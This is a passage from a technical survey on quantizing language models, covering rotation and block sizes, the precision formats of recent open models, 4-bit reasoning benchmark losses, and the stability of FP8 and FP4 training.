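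The same pattern appears if the running example has 128 values instead of 4,096, with one still equal to 100. Without rotation, blocks of 32 make the other values in the outlier's block round to zero. Those are nearly a quarter of the vector, and the average squared error is 0.25. With blocks of 16, the error is only 0.12. Rotation spreads the outlier so that it adds or subtracts 8.8 in every coordinate. The error is then about 0.2 with either block size, so rotation helps with blocks of 32 but hurts with blocks of 16.

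*Transforms for LLM Quantization* (2026) similarly finds that, in whole models, rotating within each block helps MXFP4 but makes little difference to NVFP4 at inference. *FLAMIA* used rotation during training and found no effect beyond ordinary variation between runs, so a lower error in one layer does not guarantee a better model.

### Precision in current open models

Recent open models are available with 8-bit activations, but their 4-bit versions often compress only the weights. *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks* (2026) lists official versions of Alibaba's Qwen3.5 in 16-bit, 8-bit floating-point and 4-bit integer form. The 8-bit versions store both weights and activations in 8 bits and calculate the activation scales while the model runs. The 4-bit versions use GPTQ, which quantizes only the weights. OpenAI's gpt-oss models also use a 4-bit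 format, MXFP4, only for weights.

Another approach fixes the activation scales in advance. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) describes a model that its developers trained in 16 bits and then converted to E4M3, setting each tensor's scale from the largest activation recorded for it. The conversion covers about 94% of the weights and cuts the model from 63.5 to 32 gigabytes. The parts that assign tokens to experts stay in 16 bits. Scaling to the largest activation is workable because E4M3 is a floating-point format, so one large activation barely reduces the precision of the others.

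Using 8 bits lowers scores on general tests only slightly, by 0.35 and 0.05 points for the two Qwen3 models in the OSC comparison. Four-bit activations lower scores more, especially in models that write long chains of reasoning, where an early error can affect everything that follows. Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *CodeQuant2*, tested Qwen3-4B-Thinking on the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition. Every quantized version had 4-bit weights.

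| Method | 4-bit activations | 8-bit activations |
|---|---|---|
| QuaRot | 0.4% | 17.5% |
| CodeQuant2 | 56.3% | 60.0% |

The original 16-bit model solved 68.8%. Using 8-bit activations recovers only a quarter of what QuaRot loses, so its failure comes mostly from quantizing the weights. CodeQuant2 learns both a rotation and a scale for each channel, and stores the weights of each matrix using a set of values chosen for that matrix. Reducing its activations from 8 bits to 4 lowers its score by 3.7 points here and by 7.9 on the 2026 competition. However, it quantizes only the inputs to the attention layers and to the first matrices of the MLP layers. It does not quantize the inputs to the second MLP matrix, for which OSC needed 8 bits.

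Some developers also use 8 bits during training. Liang and colleagues report that DeepSeek-V3, a large Chinese model from 2024, uses separate 8-bit scales for small blocks of values but keeps the embeddings, normalization and output layer at higher precision. Chen, Wu and colleagues found that 8-bit block formats performed nearly as well as 16 bits. A model with 3 billion weights averaged 64.05% on six tests with 8-bit floating-point numbers, 64.30% with 8-bit integers and 64.45% with 16 bits.

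Training in 4 bits is less settled. *Pretraining large language models with MXFP4 on Native FP4 Hardware* (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B in MXFP4 and found that a fixed Hadamard rotation was the only tested change that kept training stable. Calculating the weight gradients was the most sensitive part. According to the paper, the same recipe may not work for other models or for fine-tuning.

Outliers are especially dangerous in training because they can appear after the scales have been set. *Towards Fully FP8 GEMM LLM Training at Scale* (Hernández-Cano, Schlag and colleagues, 2025) chose each tensor's scale from its values in earlier training steps, which is fast but can fail if the activations suddenly grow. With 8 bits for every matrix multiplication inside the transformer blocks, including attention, all the existing designs tested became unstable. The paper's own design, which limits outliers,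 matched the 16-bit model's loss at 8 billion weights and trained 35–40% faster.

They also found that a growing tail can be an early sign of training failure. In one unsuccessful run, the kurtosis of the queries, keys and values began to grow abnormally after about 3 billion tokens. The gradients did not spike consistently until 12 billion, and the loss diverged at around 15 billion.
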